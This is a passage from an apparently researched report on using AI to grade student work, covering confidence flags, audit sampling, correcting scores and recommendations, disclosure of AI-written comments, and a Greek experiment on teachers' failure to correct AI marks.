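All the results so far come from models that have since been surpassed, but *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that better software will solve the problem. The researchers had GPT-5.5 mark three physics exams with detailed rubrics, and compared the results with official marks that a second examiner had checked. In India's final Olympiad selection camp, the software's top five students were the same five the examiners had chosen.

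The software also labelled its confidence in each part of an answer and flagged parts for human review. Of 1,898 parts from the selection camp, 1,724 had high confidence and no flag. The software's mark differed from the official mark by more than a point on only 87 of these, or 5%.

But the paper's breakdown by theory and experiment implies about 147 differences of that size in total. Examiners who checked only the 174 flagged parts would have seen about 60 of them and missed about 87, or three-fifths. The flags did help, because roughly a third of the flagged parts had a large difference, but the unflagged group was ten times as big and contained more of the large differences overall. In the invented set of 120 answers, by contrast, high-confidence scores contained less than a quarter of the errors.

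Some of the causes have also been seen in other exams. The software gave credit for plausible symbols or diagrams in answers that deserved none, and sometimes rewarded a correct-looking final answer despite serious errors in the reasoning. When a model scores a plausible answer as a good one, there is no reason to expect it to report low confidence.

Running the software several times does not reliably show which scores are wrong. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, but about a quarter of all verdicts were wrong. Even if every verdict on which the runs differed was wrong, the runs would still have agreed on more than half of the wrong verdicts.

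Agreement between runs also depends on how much randomness the software allows. AlGhamdi cites research by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself was 0.985 with randomness turned off and 0.75 with it turned up, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Higher self-agreement did not go with higher accuracy. A teacher therefore has good reason to check a score that changes between runs, but consistency is a poor reason to skip the check.

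Comparing a score with the student's other work, as Kortemeyer and colleagues do, can catch some errors that the software makes with high confidence. In one case, a strong student made a sign error and then continued correctly. GPT-5 gave one point where the teaching assistant gave two, because it did not award credit for correct steps after a mistake. The filter flagged the score because it was surprisingly low for that student. But the filter's predictions come from the software's own scores, so if the software marks the whole class too harshly, the harsh scores will look normal. The method could also miss undeserved low marks for students who usually do badly.

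### Scores near a cut-off

Small errors matter most near a boundary, as on the Saudi exam. In the Olympiad's earlier national round, the software's top 40 students included 31 of the examiners' top 40, so nine places would have gone to different students. Pathak and colleagues concluded that examiners still need to mark the papers near a cut-off.

The width of the band to check should depend on how large the errors in the software's totals typically are. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OpenAI model graded the same papers from a 60-point exam at ETH Zürich five times. Two runs typically gave a student totals about 2 points apart, and 5% of the time they would differ by more than 5.3 points. The band has to cover this variation as well as any consistent tendency to score too high or too low. If several boundaries are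 close together, the band can include nearly every student, as AlGhamdi's two-mark rule did.

Another method replaces the single score with a set of possible scores. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies it to essays. The researchers set aside some marked essays, look at how much probability the model gave to each true score, and calculate a cut-off that nearly all the true scores meet. For a new essay, the software lists every score that meets the cut-off, perhaps 3 and 4. The list contains the true score with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%. A school could send a teacher every essay whose list includes both a passing and a failing score. But the 90% is an average over all essays, so the lists could still omit the true score much more often for one group of students.

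Some schools may care more about preventing marks that are too low than marks that are too high. The chemistry researchers tried releasing a score only when the software had given full credit. This covered 27% of the answer parts. None of the released scores was too low, but about 20% were too high. Students seldom complain about undeserved marks, so these errors would probably go uncorrected. When the researchers released every score of at least half credit, the rule covered 47% of the parts, but 11% of the released scores were too low and 25% were too high.

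Checking only borderline totals misses the worst errors. If the software fails to read two pages of an exam, a student who deserves 14 may get 4, which is too far from the pass mark to count as borderline. The Massachusetts essay whose score rose from zero to six out of seven had an error of this kind. Any zero, blank or sudden drop from a student's usual work deserves a check, whatever confidence level the software reports.

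### A "teacher listens" band for speech

Reading software with a single threshold has to mark every word as right or wrong, even a doubtful one such as the "rain" that scored 64. If it had two thresholds, it could mark words above 80 as right and words below 30 as wrong, and leave everything in between unscored until a teacher has listened.

The upper threshold is fairly easy to set. In the class of 30 kindergartners described earlier, 509 of the 960 words would score at least 80, and only about 16 of those would be misread. The lower threshold is harder to set because nearly half of the roughly 300 words scoring below 50 would be read correctly, so the software should not mark these words wrong by itself. The kindergarten researchers tested no threshold below 50.

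Until a school has found a lower threshold that works on its own recordings, the teacher has to listen to every word that scores below 80. That is about 450 words, or 75 minutes at ten seconds each. If the school later found that words scoring below 30 were almost always misread, the software could mark those as errors and the teacher would have fewer to check. A few misread words will score above the upper threshold wherever it is set, and the teacher won't hear them.

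### Pensieve's confidence levels

*Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial platform of the same name for marking handwritten university work in science and mathematics. The platform has most of the settings that selective checking requires. All four authors work for the company, so the paper is a useful account of how the platform works but not independent evidence that it works well.

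The platform rates its confidence in each grade as high, medium or low. For each level, instructors can choose whether to show the automated grade, whether to show the software's transcription of the handwriting, and whether a person must confirm the grade. An instructor might accept every automated grade on homework, but accept only high-confidence grades on an exam and review the rest. The transcription has its own confidence level, which helps instructors tell whether the software misread an answer or misjudged it.

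Pensieve also has a step it calls calibration, but the word means something different here. The instructor corrects a few automated grades, and the software turns the corrections into more detailed marking instructions. This may improve the grades, but it does not test whether "high confidence" grades have the expected error rate.

The company reports that 95.4% of high-confidence grades were accurate, ranging from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry. It gives no accuracy figure for medium- or low-confidence grades. It also reports an average time saving of 65%, which comes from a formula rather than from timing instructors with and without the tool. The formula assumes that instructors spend time on the roughly 5% of high-confidence grades that are wrong and none on the rest, but instructors can't know which grades are wrong without checking them.

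Under this formula, a 65% saving means that 65% of all responses received correct, high-confidence grades. In a course with 200 students and ten questions, that is 1,300 responses. If high-confidence grades are 95.4% accurate, about 63 more responses would receive high-confidence grades that are wrong. To get the full time saving, an instructor would have to release those 63 grades without checking them.

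### Auditing the scores nobody checks

Suppose a teacher audits 60 randomly chosen scores from a large pool of released ones and finds no errors. If 5% of the scores in the pool were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So a clean sample of 60 makes an error rate much above 5% unlikely, but does not rule out 3% or 4%.

If a teacher checks a sample of scores and finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To bring it down to 1%, the teacher would need to check about 300 scores without finding an error. A single class rarely has that many available, so audits work better for a department or district that uses the same tool and rubric in many classes. The sample should also be spread across many students. Sixty words from one child's recording give much less information than one word from each of 60 children,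 because that child's accent or a bad microphone can affect all 60 words.

If teachors already check every low- and medium-confidence score, the audit sample should come from the high-confidence scores. Texas sends people a random sample of responses as well as the low-confidence ones, which is the right combination. A sample of only low-confidence scores would make the software look less accurate than it is and would miss errors in high-confidence scores.

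A simple random sample can also include too few scores from smaller groups of students to estimate their error rates well. If 10% of the students are English learners, a sample of 60 will include about six of their scores. Even if all six are right, the error rate for English learners could be as high as 39%. The school should instead draw a separate sample from each group it has reason to worry about, such as 60 scores from English learners and 60 from everyone else.

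The overall error rate then has to weight each group by its share of the students. Suppose the teacher finds six errors among the 60 English learners' scores and three among the 60 scores from other students, or 10% and 5%. Combining the two samples gives 9 errors in 120, or 7.5%. But English learners are only a tenth of the students, so the estimated rate for the school is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.5%. The 10% rate for English learners is also worth reporting separately, since the average would hide it.

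When an audit finds an error, the teacher should look for its cause before assuming that only one score is wrong. If the software misread a crossed-out answer, the teacher should check other crossed-out answers. If it rejected a valid method, the teacher should look for that method in the whole class's work.

An audit result applies only to the version of the tool that produced the scores. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested language models on marking a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, then added a short instruction to be strict. With 14 of the 17 open models, the average error rose to at least 8 marks out of 35 or the model stopped marking altogether. On a second exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better. A school that changes even one line of its marking instructions therefore needs a new audit, and probably a new threshold.

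## Correcting scores, recommendations and comments before release

A teacher can usually correct a wrong score in a few seconds. It takes longer to undo anything the software or the school has already done with that score, such as placing a child in a reading group, choosing practice lessons or sending a report home. Wrong comments need different treatment because they don't change any total, so the teacher has to read them to find the errors.

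### An override from start to finish

A complete override has six steps:

1. Open the evidence. Play the recording, or read the part of the essay that the score depends on, before choosing a new score.
2. Change the smallest wrong item, such as one word or one rubric level.
3. Let the software recalculate the total.
4. Record the old score, the new score and the reason.
5. Update everything that used the old score.
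6. If the student or a parent has already seen the result, tell them what changed and why.

Teachers are most likely to skip the second step. A teacher who thinks a reading score looks low could type in a higher total, but the words marked wrong by mistake would stay marked wrong, and any list of the child's weak skills would still reflect those errors. Correcting the items avoids this. In one test from Renaissance, an American assessment company, the teacher changes the points on a single item and the software recalculates the total.

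Teachers need to check the reading time as well as the words. Renaissance's *Editing Star CBM Assessment Scores* explains how to change both the items and the time spent on a test. If a child reads 87 words correctly in 60 seconds but someone enters 50 seconds, the rate becomes 104 words per minute instead of 87, even though every word is marked accurately.

Some products don't keep the automated score after a teacher changes it. In Summit K12's writing tests for English learners, a teacher's new score permanently erases the automated one, although the teacher can edit the new score later. Teachers should write down the automated score before saving a new one, so that their department can check whether the software marks too low.

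A one-line note is enough to explain a correction, for example "78 to 87. Restored nine words: six final consonants normal in her dialect, two sounded out, one self-correction." After twenty such notes, a reading coordinator may notice that most corrections have the same cause and change a setting. Literably collects a similar record for its phonics tests, where a teacher who disagrees with a mark listens to the audio and types what the child said. A colleague can check a typed response such as "wain" against the recording, whereas a mark changed from wrong to right without that detail shows only that somebody disagreed.

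### Nine words and a reading group

Suppose a child attempts 95 words in a minute and the software marks 17 of them wrong. The child's score is 78 words correct per minute, which is below the school's cut-off of 80 for extra support (an invented figure). The teacher listens to the recording and marks nine of the 17 words as correct.

| | Before the correction | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words marked wrong | 17 | 8 |
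| Words correct per minute | 78 | 87 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 92% |
| Below the cut-off of 80 | Yes | No |
| Reading group | Support | Support, unless something changes it |

Playing the whole recording takes one minute, while replaying the 17 words marked wrong separately, at ten seconds each, would take nearly three. A teacher who checks only those words can raise the score but not lower it, because they won't hear any misread words that the software marked correct. That hardly matters in this case, since the software would need to have missed eight misread words for the score of 87 to fall below the cut-off. For a child whose corrected score is 81, two missed words would be enough.

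A correction can fail at the last row of the table. Suppose the software put the child in the support group on Monday and the teacher corrected the score on Wednesday. If the group list does not update, the child keeps leaving class for support, perhaps for four half-hour sessions a week. Over six weeks, the child would spend 12 hours in teaching they may not need and take a place that another child might need. The mistake is also harder to find than it was before the correction, because anyone who opens the report will see the corrected score of 87 and assume that the group was based on it.

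Products differ in what they update when a teacher changes a score. EPS Learning tells teachers to save the new marks and then check the reports, which should show the new scores. One95's *Assessment Summary Page* warns that a student's overall results and recommended resources "may dynamically update" as a teacher rescores. In Summit K12's speaking and writing tests, the student's learning path adjusts if the new score is at a higher level. The company doesn't describe a change for lower scores, so a teacher who lowers a score should check the path.

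Copies outside the software will not update. Amira Learning lets administrators export reports as spreadsheet files, and a file saved on Monday will still show the uncorrected score of 78 in June. The first time a correction moves a child's score across a cut-off, someone should open every report and list that uses the score and note which ones did not update. The school will need to correct those by hand for the rest of the year.

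Correcting one score sometimes leaves a child "at risk" because of another. The Nebraska Department of Education's *Amira Threshold Levels 2025-2026* (2025) covers three results from Amira's test: reading mastery, oral reading fluency and dyslexia risk. A child in second or third grade counts as at risk if any of the three is on the wrong side of its cut-off. If each result wrongly flagged 5% of good readers, and the errors were unrelated, about 14% of good readers would get at least one false flag.

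The errors probably overlap, because Amira's reading mastery score includes oral reading fluency. The same nine words could have lowered two of the three results, so a teacher who corrects them should check that both scores have changed.

### When rescoring is the wrong remedy

Rescoring corrects the marks on the passage a child read, but it cannot show how the child would have done on a different one. According to EPS Learning, a long pause can lower the score so much that the software switches to an easier passage. The teacher can score every word of the easier passage accurately and still not know whether the child can read at grade level. HMH's *See the Score. Hear the Story* (2026) announced that teachers can now play the recording of the easier passage in Amira, which should help them decide whether a very low result reflects the child's reading or something else. If something else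 caused the low result, the child needs a new test.

Scores can also be too high. In EPS Learning's experience, this is most often because an adult helped the child. The company advises rescoring if possible and otherwise retesting, after which the practice lessons adjust to the child's own ability. Families are unlikely to complain about inflated scores, so teachers have to look for them.

Companies give different advice on when to retest a child. EPS Learning suggests another try for a child who was distracted. Amira Learning's New Mexico manual allows a retest if a child received meaningful help, didn't get a needed accommodation or had someone else take the test, but not because of illness or disruption. The stricter rule helps limit selective retesting, though it may seem harsh to a child who had a bad morning. Reading rates vary from one attempt to the next, so if teachers retest only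 the children with surprisingly low scores, some of those scores will rise by luck, while the luckily high scores stay. Schools should apply the rule they choose to surprisingly high scores as well as surprisingly low ones.

Teachers can retest a student with Amira's short tests of single skills, which take three to seven minutes, but the results do not replace the main score. A short fluency test can confirm a teacher's suspicion that the score is wrong, but to correct it, the teacher still has to rescore the original passage or assign the full test.

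### What a correction changes in Amira

Oklahoma's education department hosts Amira Learning's guidance on rescoring passages for children with articulation difficulties. The only immediate effect it describes is that the child's score becomes correct. It does not mention reading groups or risk labels, so teachers have to check those themselves.

The company also pools teachers' corrections for periodic retraining, so their effect on later scores is delayed and indirect. A child who says "wain" for "rain" may need the same correction again next month. The guidance says that rescoring can improve accuracy for individual students over time, but this can happen only if a retrained model gets better at speech like theirs in general.

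Rescoring also comes too late for Amira's tutoring sessions, where the software responds to apparent errors while the child is reading. A child who read "rain" correctly may already have heard a correction by the time a teacher changes the mark. Amira Learning's rule of thumb is that if a teacher can understand a child, so can the software. This seems to conflict with the company's own guidance for children whom the software misscores. For a child with a known articulation difficulty, it would be sensible for someone to listen to every test that affects a decision and to sit in on the first few practice sessions.

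Some districts do not contribute to retraining. Amira Learning says it uses student data to improve its models only with a district's consent and can exclude a district's data. In an excluded district, correcting one child's score does not improve the model for other children.

### Learning from mistaken corrections

Amira Learning's manual lists more than five years of teachers' rescoring among the software's training data, along with over 10,000 hours of recordings labelled by specialists. Teachers' corrections are useful because they come from real classrooms, with the noise and range of voices that the software has to handle. But training adjusts a model to match its labels, so wrong labels train it to make mistakes.

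The most likely problem is that teachers correct only the errors they can see. In the earlier example, a class of 30 kindergartners used a different company's software, which caught 155 misread words, accepted another 47 and marked 144 correctly read words as wrong. If a teacher replayed every word marked wrong, restored all 144 without a mistake and saved the results, the 47 misread words would still be marked correct. If a company then treated the saved results as fully checked, 47 of the 202 misread words, or 23%, would enter the training data with the wrong label, and the next version would learn to accept more readings like them.

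Teachers could make this worse if, out of kindness, they mark a misread word as correct because the child obviously knew it. If that happened to 15 of the 155 misread words that the software had caught, the share of misread words with wrong labels would rise to 31%.

Teachers' mistakes about dialect could instead make the software stricter. Curriculum Associates' *Speech Recognition Bias in the Classroom* gives the example of "ask", which speakers of some dialects pronounce "aks". Both pronunciations are valid, and the company argues that teachers should be able to override a tool that rejects one of them. But a teacher who hears "aks" as a misreading might override a correct score. That would put one wrong word on the child's report, but many such changes in a pool of training data could also affect how the software scores children in other schools.

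Labels from specialists should limit the damage, particularly since Amira Learning's labelling rules separate pronunciation differences from reading errors. Companies could also count a word as checked only if the teacher played its recording, have a second person listen to a sample of the corrections, and test each new version of the software on expert-marked recordings before releasing it. Logging the teacher's reason for each correction would also help, because "dialect" and "noise" call for different changes to the software.

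### Overriding a group, lesson or intervention

A score can be right even when the recommendation based on it is wrong. For example, a child may read 78 words correctly, be recommended for a support group, and then get glasses the following week. The teacher should then change the group and leave the score alone. Raising the score to 82 would also get the child out of the support group now, but it would mislead next year's teacher and anyone who measures the child's progress.

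Some tools make changes easy. In Amira, for example, teachers forming reading groups can rearrange a list by dragging students' names. Knowing when to make a change is harder. Education Week (2024) reported that researchers advise teachers to compare the data from adaptive learning tools with other information about their students.

The Washington state pilot of Colleague AI, a classroom platform, shows why this helps. The platform summarised what each student had asked the AI and where the student seemed to struggle. According to *AI as a Teaching Partner*, teachers rated the summaries mostly or completely representative of what they knew in 64% of their responses about individual students. The largest mismatches involved curious students who had been testing what the AI could do. The software tended to describe these students as less engaged and needing extra academic support. Their teachers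 could recognise the mistake because they knew the students.

Overriding a recommendation can also do harm, at least in the best available study. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) analysed records of 4,460 American high-school students who used Cognitive Tutor, an algebra teaching program. The program normally keeps students on a section until it estimates they have mastered the skills or they run out of problems, but teachers can move them on sooner.

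The records suggested that teachers moved students forward before mastery for several reasons. Some wanted struggling students to catch up with the class, some let students skip easy material, and some moved groups of students to topics coming up in a state exam. These students appeared to score lower on the final test as a result, although the effect varied widely between classrooms.

The study was observational, so teachers may have moved students who would have done badly anyway. The researchers adjusted for measured differences between students and found that unmeasured differences were fairly unlikely to explain the result.

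The records came from a large randomised trial in which Cognitive Tutor improved high-school algebra scores in its second year but not in its first. Yet students moved on without mastery, and worked through units out of order, much more often in the second year. Schools had requested much of the reordering in advance to fit state standards or exam dates. Planned changes to the sequence may therefore have been harmless or even useful, while pulling individual students out of unfinished sections held them back. The study cannot confirm this, because students also used the program less in the second year, for a median of 24 hours instead of 33.

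Evidence from algebra software of that period does not apply directly to reading groups, but it is a good reason for teachers to treat an override as a prediction and check it later. A teacher who moves a child out of a support group could write down why and listen to the child read again three weeks later. If the child has fallen behind, the software's recommendation was probably the better one.

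### A comment the teacher had not seen

A school first has to decide whether students may see comments before a teacher does. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, an essay on the education news site EdSurge, Swanson (2026) describes switching from one arrangement to the other. Swanson teaches engineering and built the tool after two days of school trips in 2024 left about 450 assignments to grade. Its automatic return feature could send a grade and a comment to the student without any action from the teacher, even for late work.

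A student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had persuaded him to redo the assignment and hand it in again. Swanson had never seen the comment. It contained no mistakes, but the student wrongly believed that his teacher had judged the work and chosen those words.

In April 2026 Swanson removed automatic return. The AI still drafts every grade and comment against a rubric, but the drafts now go to a review page where Swanson can edit, reject or return them. Swanson argues that the teacher has to compare the student's work with the rubric, and that glancing at a draft and clicking "approve" does not count as review.

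The story is a weaker argument against automatic return than it first appears. The comment was accurate and timely, and it led the student to improve his work. The problem was that he was wrong about who wrote it, which a label could have prevented without any delay. Teachers also may not have time to review comments on daily assignments. At 30 seconds each, 450 assignments take nearly four hours. Before building the tool, Swanson would have marked that many assignments only as done or not done, without comments.

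A label lets students know that a machine wrote a comment, but the stronger reasons for review are to catch wrong comments and give students a teacher's attention, which a label can't do. These reasons matter more for a final grade than for a draft.

### What the Washington students objected to

The pilot in Washington state is the closest look at how school students react to these arrangements. Both Tian et al. and *AI as a Teaching Partner* report on it, so their findings count as one piece of evidence. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 21 paid volunteer teachers tried Colleague AI, and 19 of them used its grading tool. Their students handed in 936 pieces of work in 33 classrooms. The researchers, some of whom were employees of the company, worked with the teachers on the platform's design. They did not interview students, so the students' views come from their teachers.

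When one science teacher asked students whether they would mind if the AI graded all their work, they all objected. They wanted the teacher to read what they had written and notice their jokes and emotions, and they feared that the AI would treat the work like a checklist. The teacher thought the AI's comments were better than the ones he or she would have written, so better comments might not have changed the students' minds.

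The same students thought the AI would be great for checking their work before they handed it in. They apparently objected to AI replacing the teacher as the reader of finished work.

Teachers similarly trusted the tool's comments more than its scores. A marine biology teacher set a test worth 10 points, and the tool scored some students out of 20. An engineering teacher found that the tool took off points for things that were not in the rubric. The biology teacher still found the comments fairly accurate, and several teachers described them as a useful first draft. Trust was lowest in mathematics and computer science and highest in English and Spanish.

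The comments were far from reliable, however. In a survey that 13 of the teachers completed, 57% called them clear and useful, 24% vague or unhelpful, and 18% incorrect or misleading. That 18% is only two or three people, but it is enough to make releasing unreviewed comments on final work a poor idea.

### The case for fast comments on drafts

Drafts are different because the student can still act on a comment, or ignore it, before the work is graded. A programming teacher in the pilot said that students normally waited three or four days for a response, but with the AI they could start improving their work at once. An English teacher reported that some struggling students became more confident when they could get feedback before showing their writing to others.

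Fast feedback alone did not lead many students to revise. On average, only 8.7% submitted work more than once, partly because some teachers allowed only one submission. The highest rate, 67%, was in a classroom where the teacher had told students to submit a first draft to the AI and use its feedback in the final version. Schools that want students to revise should probably make revision part of the assignment.

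Unreviewed comments will include mistakes. On the Saudi exam, AlGhamdi judged about one comment in 20 to be wholly or partly wrong. At that rate, if 150 students each received three comments on a draft, about 22 of the 450 comments would contain a mistake. This may be acceptable on a draft in exchange for quick feedback, if students know that nobody has checked the comments and can ask the teacher about any that seem odd.

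Leaving out the score also helps. The pilot's teachers trusted scores less than comments, and a score can distract from the advice. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Butler and Nisan in which sixth-graders who received only comments were more motivated and did better work than those who received grades, with or without comments. The comments should also be short. A language teacher in the pilot said the feedback overwhelmed students and wished it could be limited to a few points.

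When the final version arrives, the teacher should be able to see what the AI advised. Otherwise a student may lose marks for following its advice, and the teacher will not know why the essay changed.

### Editing a drafted comment

For finished work, a teacher should check a drafted comment for accuracy before style. The teacher should first check that what the comment describes is in the student's work, and then that the comment agrees with the score, including any score the teacher has just changed. If the software does not rewrite the comment after an override, a student whose level for evidence rises from 2 to 4 may still read that the essay "lacks evidence".

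The teacher can then make the AI's advice more specific. For example, a student might quote a letter about a mill closing but never explain why it matters, and the AI might comment, "Good use of quotations. Consider deepening your analysis." A better comment would be, "Your second quotation shows that the mill closed. Add a sentence on why that made families leave." The teacher has to read the paragraph to write this comment, but writing it then takes perhaps 20 seconds.

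Changing the tone is easier but helps the student less. One English teacher in the pilot pasted the AI's feedback into a chatbot and asked for a single paragraph "in teacher voice". The result may have been shorter and friendlier, which students had reason to welcome. But a comment that sounds like the teacher is more convincing even when it is wrong, so teachers should check the facts before changing the tone.

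When a draft comment doesn't match how the teacher would respond, it is quicker to delete it and write two sentences than to edit it. A mathematics teacher said that the tool saved time only if its comments matched the teacher's own, because otherwise the teacher had to redo them.

### Disclosure and the teacher's name

A student who receives a comment through the class website will normally assume the teacher wrote it. Swanson recommends telling students exactly what happens, for example that "comments and grades are drafted by AI and reviewed by the teacher". Students told only that "AI may be used" don't know whether anyone read their work. An administrator at Swanson's school also wanted the information in the syllabus so that parents would see it. Swanson adds that schools should be ready to say where student work goes and whether the company stores it or trains models on it.

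A general notice is not enough if the class uses more than one arrangement. Each comment then needs its own label:

| Comment | What the teacher did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Instant advice on a draft | Nothing yet | "AI wrote this. Your teacher has not checked it." |
| AI comment on finished work | Compared it with the work and edited it if necessary | "AI drafted this. Ms Ortiz checked it against your work." |
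| Teacher's own comment | Wrote it | "Ms Ortiz" |

The middle label is true only if the teacher does the checking. Borchers and colleagues found that about half of the teachers they studied never changed an AI comment. Some of them may have read every comment and agreed with it. But a teacher who approves a whole class's comments without reading them should use the first label, even though the software records the comments as reviewed.

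Disclosure may also help teachers find mistakes that they missed in review. Swanson found that students would readily say that the AI had got something wrong, but would not tell a teacher face to face that the teacher had made a mistake. This is one teacher's impression, from students who knew that their teacher had built the tool, so it may not hold elsewhere.

### Correcting a result the student has already seen

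Swanson's tool sometimes took off points for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint. When students complained, Swanson looked at the work and gave the points back. Swanson and the administrator agreed that a teacher should re-grade any contested work by hand, whether or not AI was involved. Formal appeals need more than this, but an informal conversation can settle most simple errors.

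The student should get a specific explanation. "We have updated your score" does not explain what happened to a child who spent a week in the wrong group. The teacher could say, "The program misheard nine words. You read 87 correctly, not 78, so you are moving to Mr Khan's group tomorrow." Parents who received the first report need the same message, because they may have started extra practice at home or begun to worry about dyslexia.

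Relying on complaints is unfair to students who don't make them. If one student lost points because of a cropped screenshot, others may have too, and the quieter ones will probably accept the lower grade. The teacher should check the other students' screenshots before returning the corrected score to the student who complained.

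## Whether teachers notice wrong scores

Teachers often notice that a score is wrong but move it only part of the way to the right one. In a 2026 experiment in Greece, an on-screen checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, yet teachers corrected only about half of the error in marks that were too low. They corrected slightly less when they believed the mark came from AI.

Two tendencies could explain this. *Anchoring* is the tendency to make a judgement closer to a number one has already seen. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 14 sees an automated score of 10 and settles on 12. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. A teacher may be showing automation bias if they play a recording, clearly hear "rain" and still leave the word marked as misread.

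### A wrong mark of 5 out of 10

Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 teachers from ordinary day schools across Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5/10, which was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, while the rest saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

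The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. If a teacher left the 5 unchanged, the gap would be 3 points.

| Original mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI mark | Difference after adjustment (plausible range) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

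When the mark was too low, the AI label increased the gap by 22% after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without this adjustment, the averages differ by 14%.

The 22% refers to the average size of the remaining error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from the university of one of the researchers, instead describes it as a lower likelihood of correction. The same average could arise in different ways. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair 8, about 46% would have kept a colleague's mark and 53% an AI mark. But nobody would have kept the mark if every teacher had moved it about halfway.

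### Anchoring and the AI label

Most of the remaining error also occurred when teachers believed that a colleague had given the mark. In that case, they removed only 54% of the error from low marks and 35% from high ones. The AI label added 0.3 points to an existing gap of 1.4. A school that replaced its software with a human first marker would therefore still have most of the error if reviewers could see the first marker's marks.

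Goulas and colleagues attribute this to strong anchoring. That is plausible but not fully established, because every teacher saw a first mark, so the experiment can't show how far from the fair mark they would have been without one. Some may have wanted to give partial credit for a wrong answer, or disliked giving any student 2 out of 10. Reluctance to give low marks would also explain why teachers corrected high marks less than low ones.

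The evidence about the label is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. They detected no effect on marks that were too high, but the effect could plausibly be as large as the one on marks that were too low. A separate test on all the teachers together did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too high or too low.

The experiment's public registration gives a small reason for caution. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to compare 300 teachers who saw a colleague's mark with 300 who saw an AI mark. The entry does not mention separating low marks from high ones, and the main finding appears only for low marks. Still, a result this strong would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000 if the label had no effect, so it remains convincing after allowing for two comparisons.

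Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* preferred strict software. The averages from the Greek experiment partly support that preference, since low AI marks ended up closer to the fair mark than high ones did. But teachers also gave low marks more benefit of the doubt when they came from AI than when they came from a colleague, and any error that remained left the student with too few points.

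### Why teachers might trust a strict AI

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect on low marks could have passed through each rating. Perceived ability accounted for 73% and responsibility for 47%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap. The researchers' explanation is that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence.

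The article is inconsistent about a key step in this argument. One passage links the AI label to higher ratings of ability. In another, teachers rated the AI below the human colleague for both low and high marks, though by less when the mark was low. If the second passage is right, the statistics imply that teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place, which contradicts the explanation. Teachers also rated the grader after choosing a mark, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The label had an effect, but the reason is still uncertain.

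What people say about AI can also differ from how they use it. On average, the Greek teachers were neutral about whether AI could grade fairly and slightly unwilling to let it grade, yet they corrected a strict AI's scores less fully than a strict colleague's. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it just as much. A school therefore can't judge how well its teachers check a tool by asking whether they trust it.

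The label had a clear effect on low marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It had no detectable effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those less confident with technology. Monash Business School reported that the younger, more educated and more confident groups were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

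That goes further than the results allow. Detecting an effect in one group but not another does not prove that the groups differ, and the researchers advise caution because some of the ranges overlap. The analysis also compares AI marks with colleagues' marks within each group, so younger teachers could show a large difference because they were especially good at correcting colleagues' marks, even if they corrected AI marks only as well as older teachers did. This evidence does not justify choosing reviewers by age or technical confidence.

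### An easy task in a short survey

The survey took a median of about seven minutes, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed response. No real student's grade depended on the answer. The screen showed no reasons for the mark, no confidence score and no record of past accuracy. Because each teacher marked only one exercise, the experiment can't show whether people become more trusting after 50 correct scores or more suspicious after an obvious mistake. Every original mark was 5 and every error was 3 points, so results might differ for smaller errors or marks near a pass boundary.

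The checklist made the task much easier than ordinary marking. The researchers argue that if experts miss visible errors, they will miss subtle ones even more often. Subtle errors probably are harder to catch, but marking conditions also differ between the study and a classroom. A teacher who knows the student, and may have to defend the grade to a parent, has more reason to be careful than an anonymous survey respondent, but may also have 150 essays to mark and less time for each. The researchers accept that real conditions could change the result in either direction.

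A larger trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), could fill the most important gap in the evidence. Its registered plan is for 3,000 teachers each to mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. The first group would show how teachers mark the same work without AI. The researchers also planned to vary the student's name to test whether AI widens or narrows any differences in how teachers mark identical work. The trial was due to end in July 2026, but its registry entry lists no results.

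### When review makes scores worse

Whether review helps depends on how many right scores teachers spoil as well as how many wrong ones they fix. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *d* the share of wrong scores that reviewers fix, and *w* the share of right scores that they spoil. After review, the share of wrong scores is

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the software gets 10% of scores wrong and teachers fix half of those. If they also make 3% of the right scores wrong, the final error rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 7.7%, so review helps. If they make 6% of the right scores wrong, the final error rate is 10.4%, slightly worse than releasing the scores without review.

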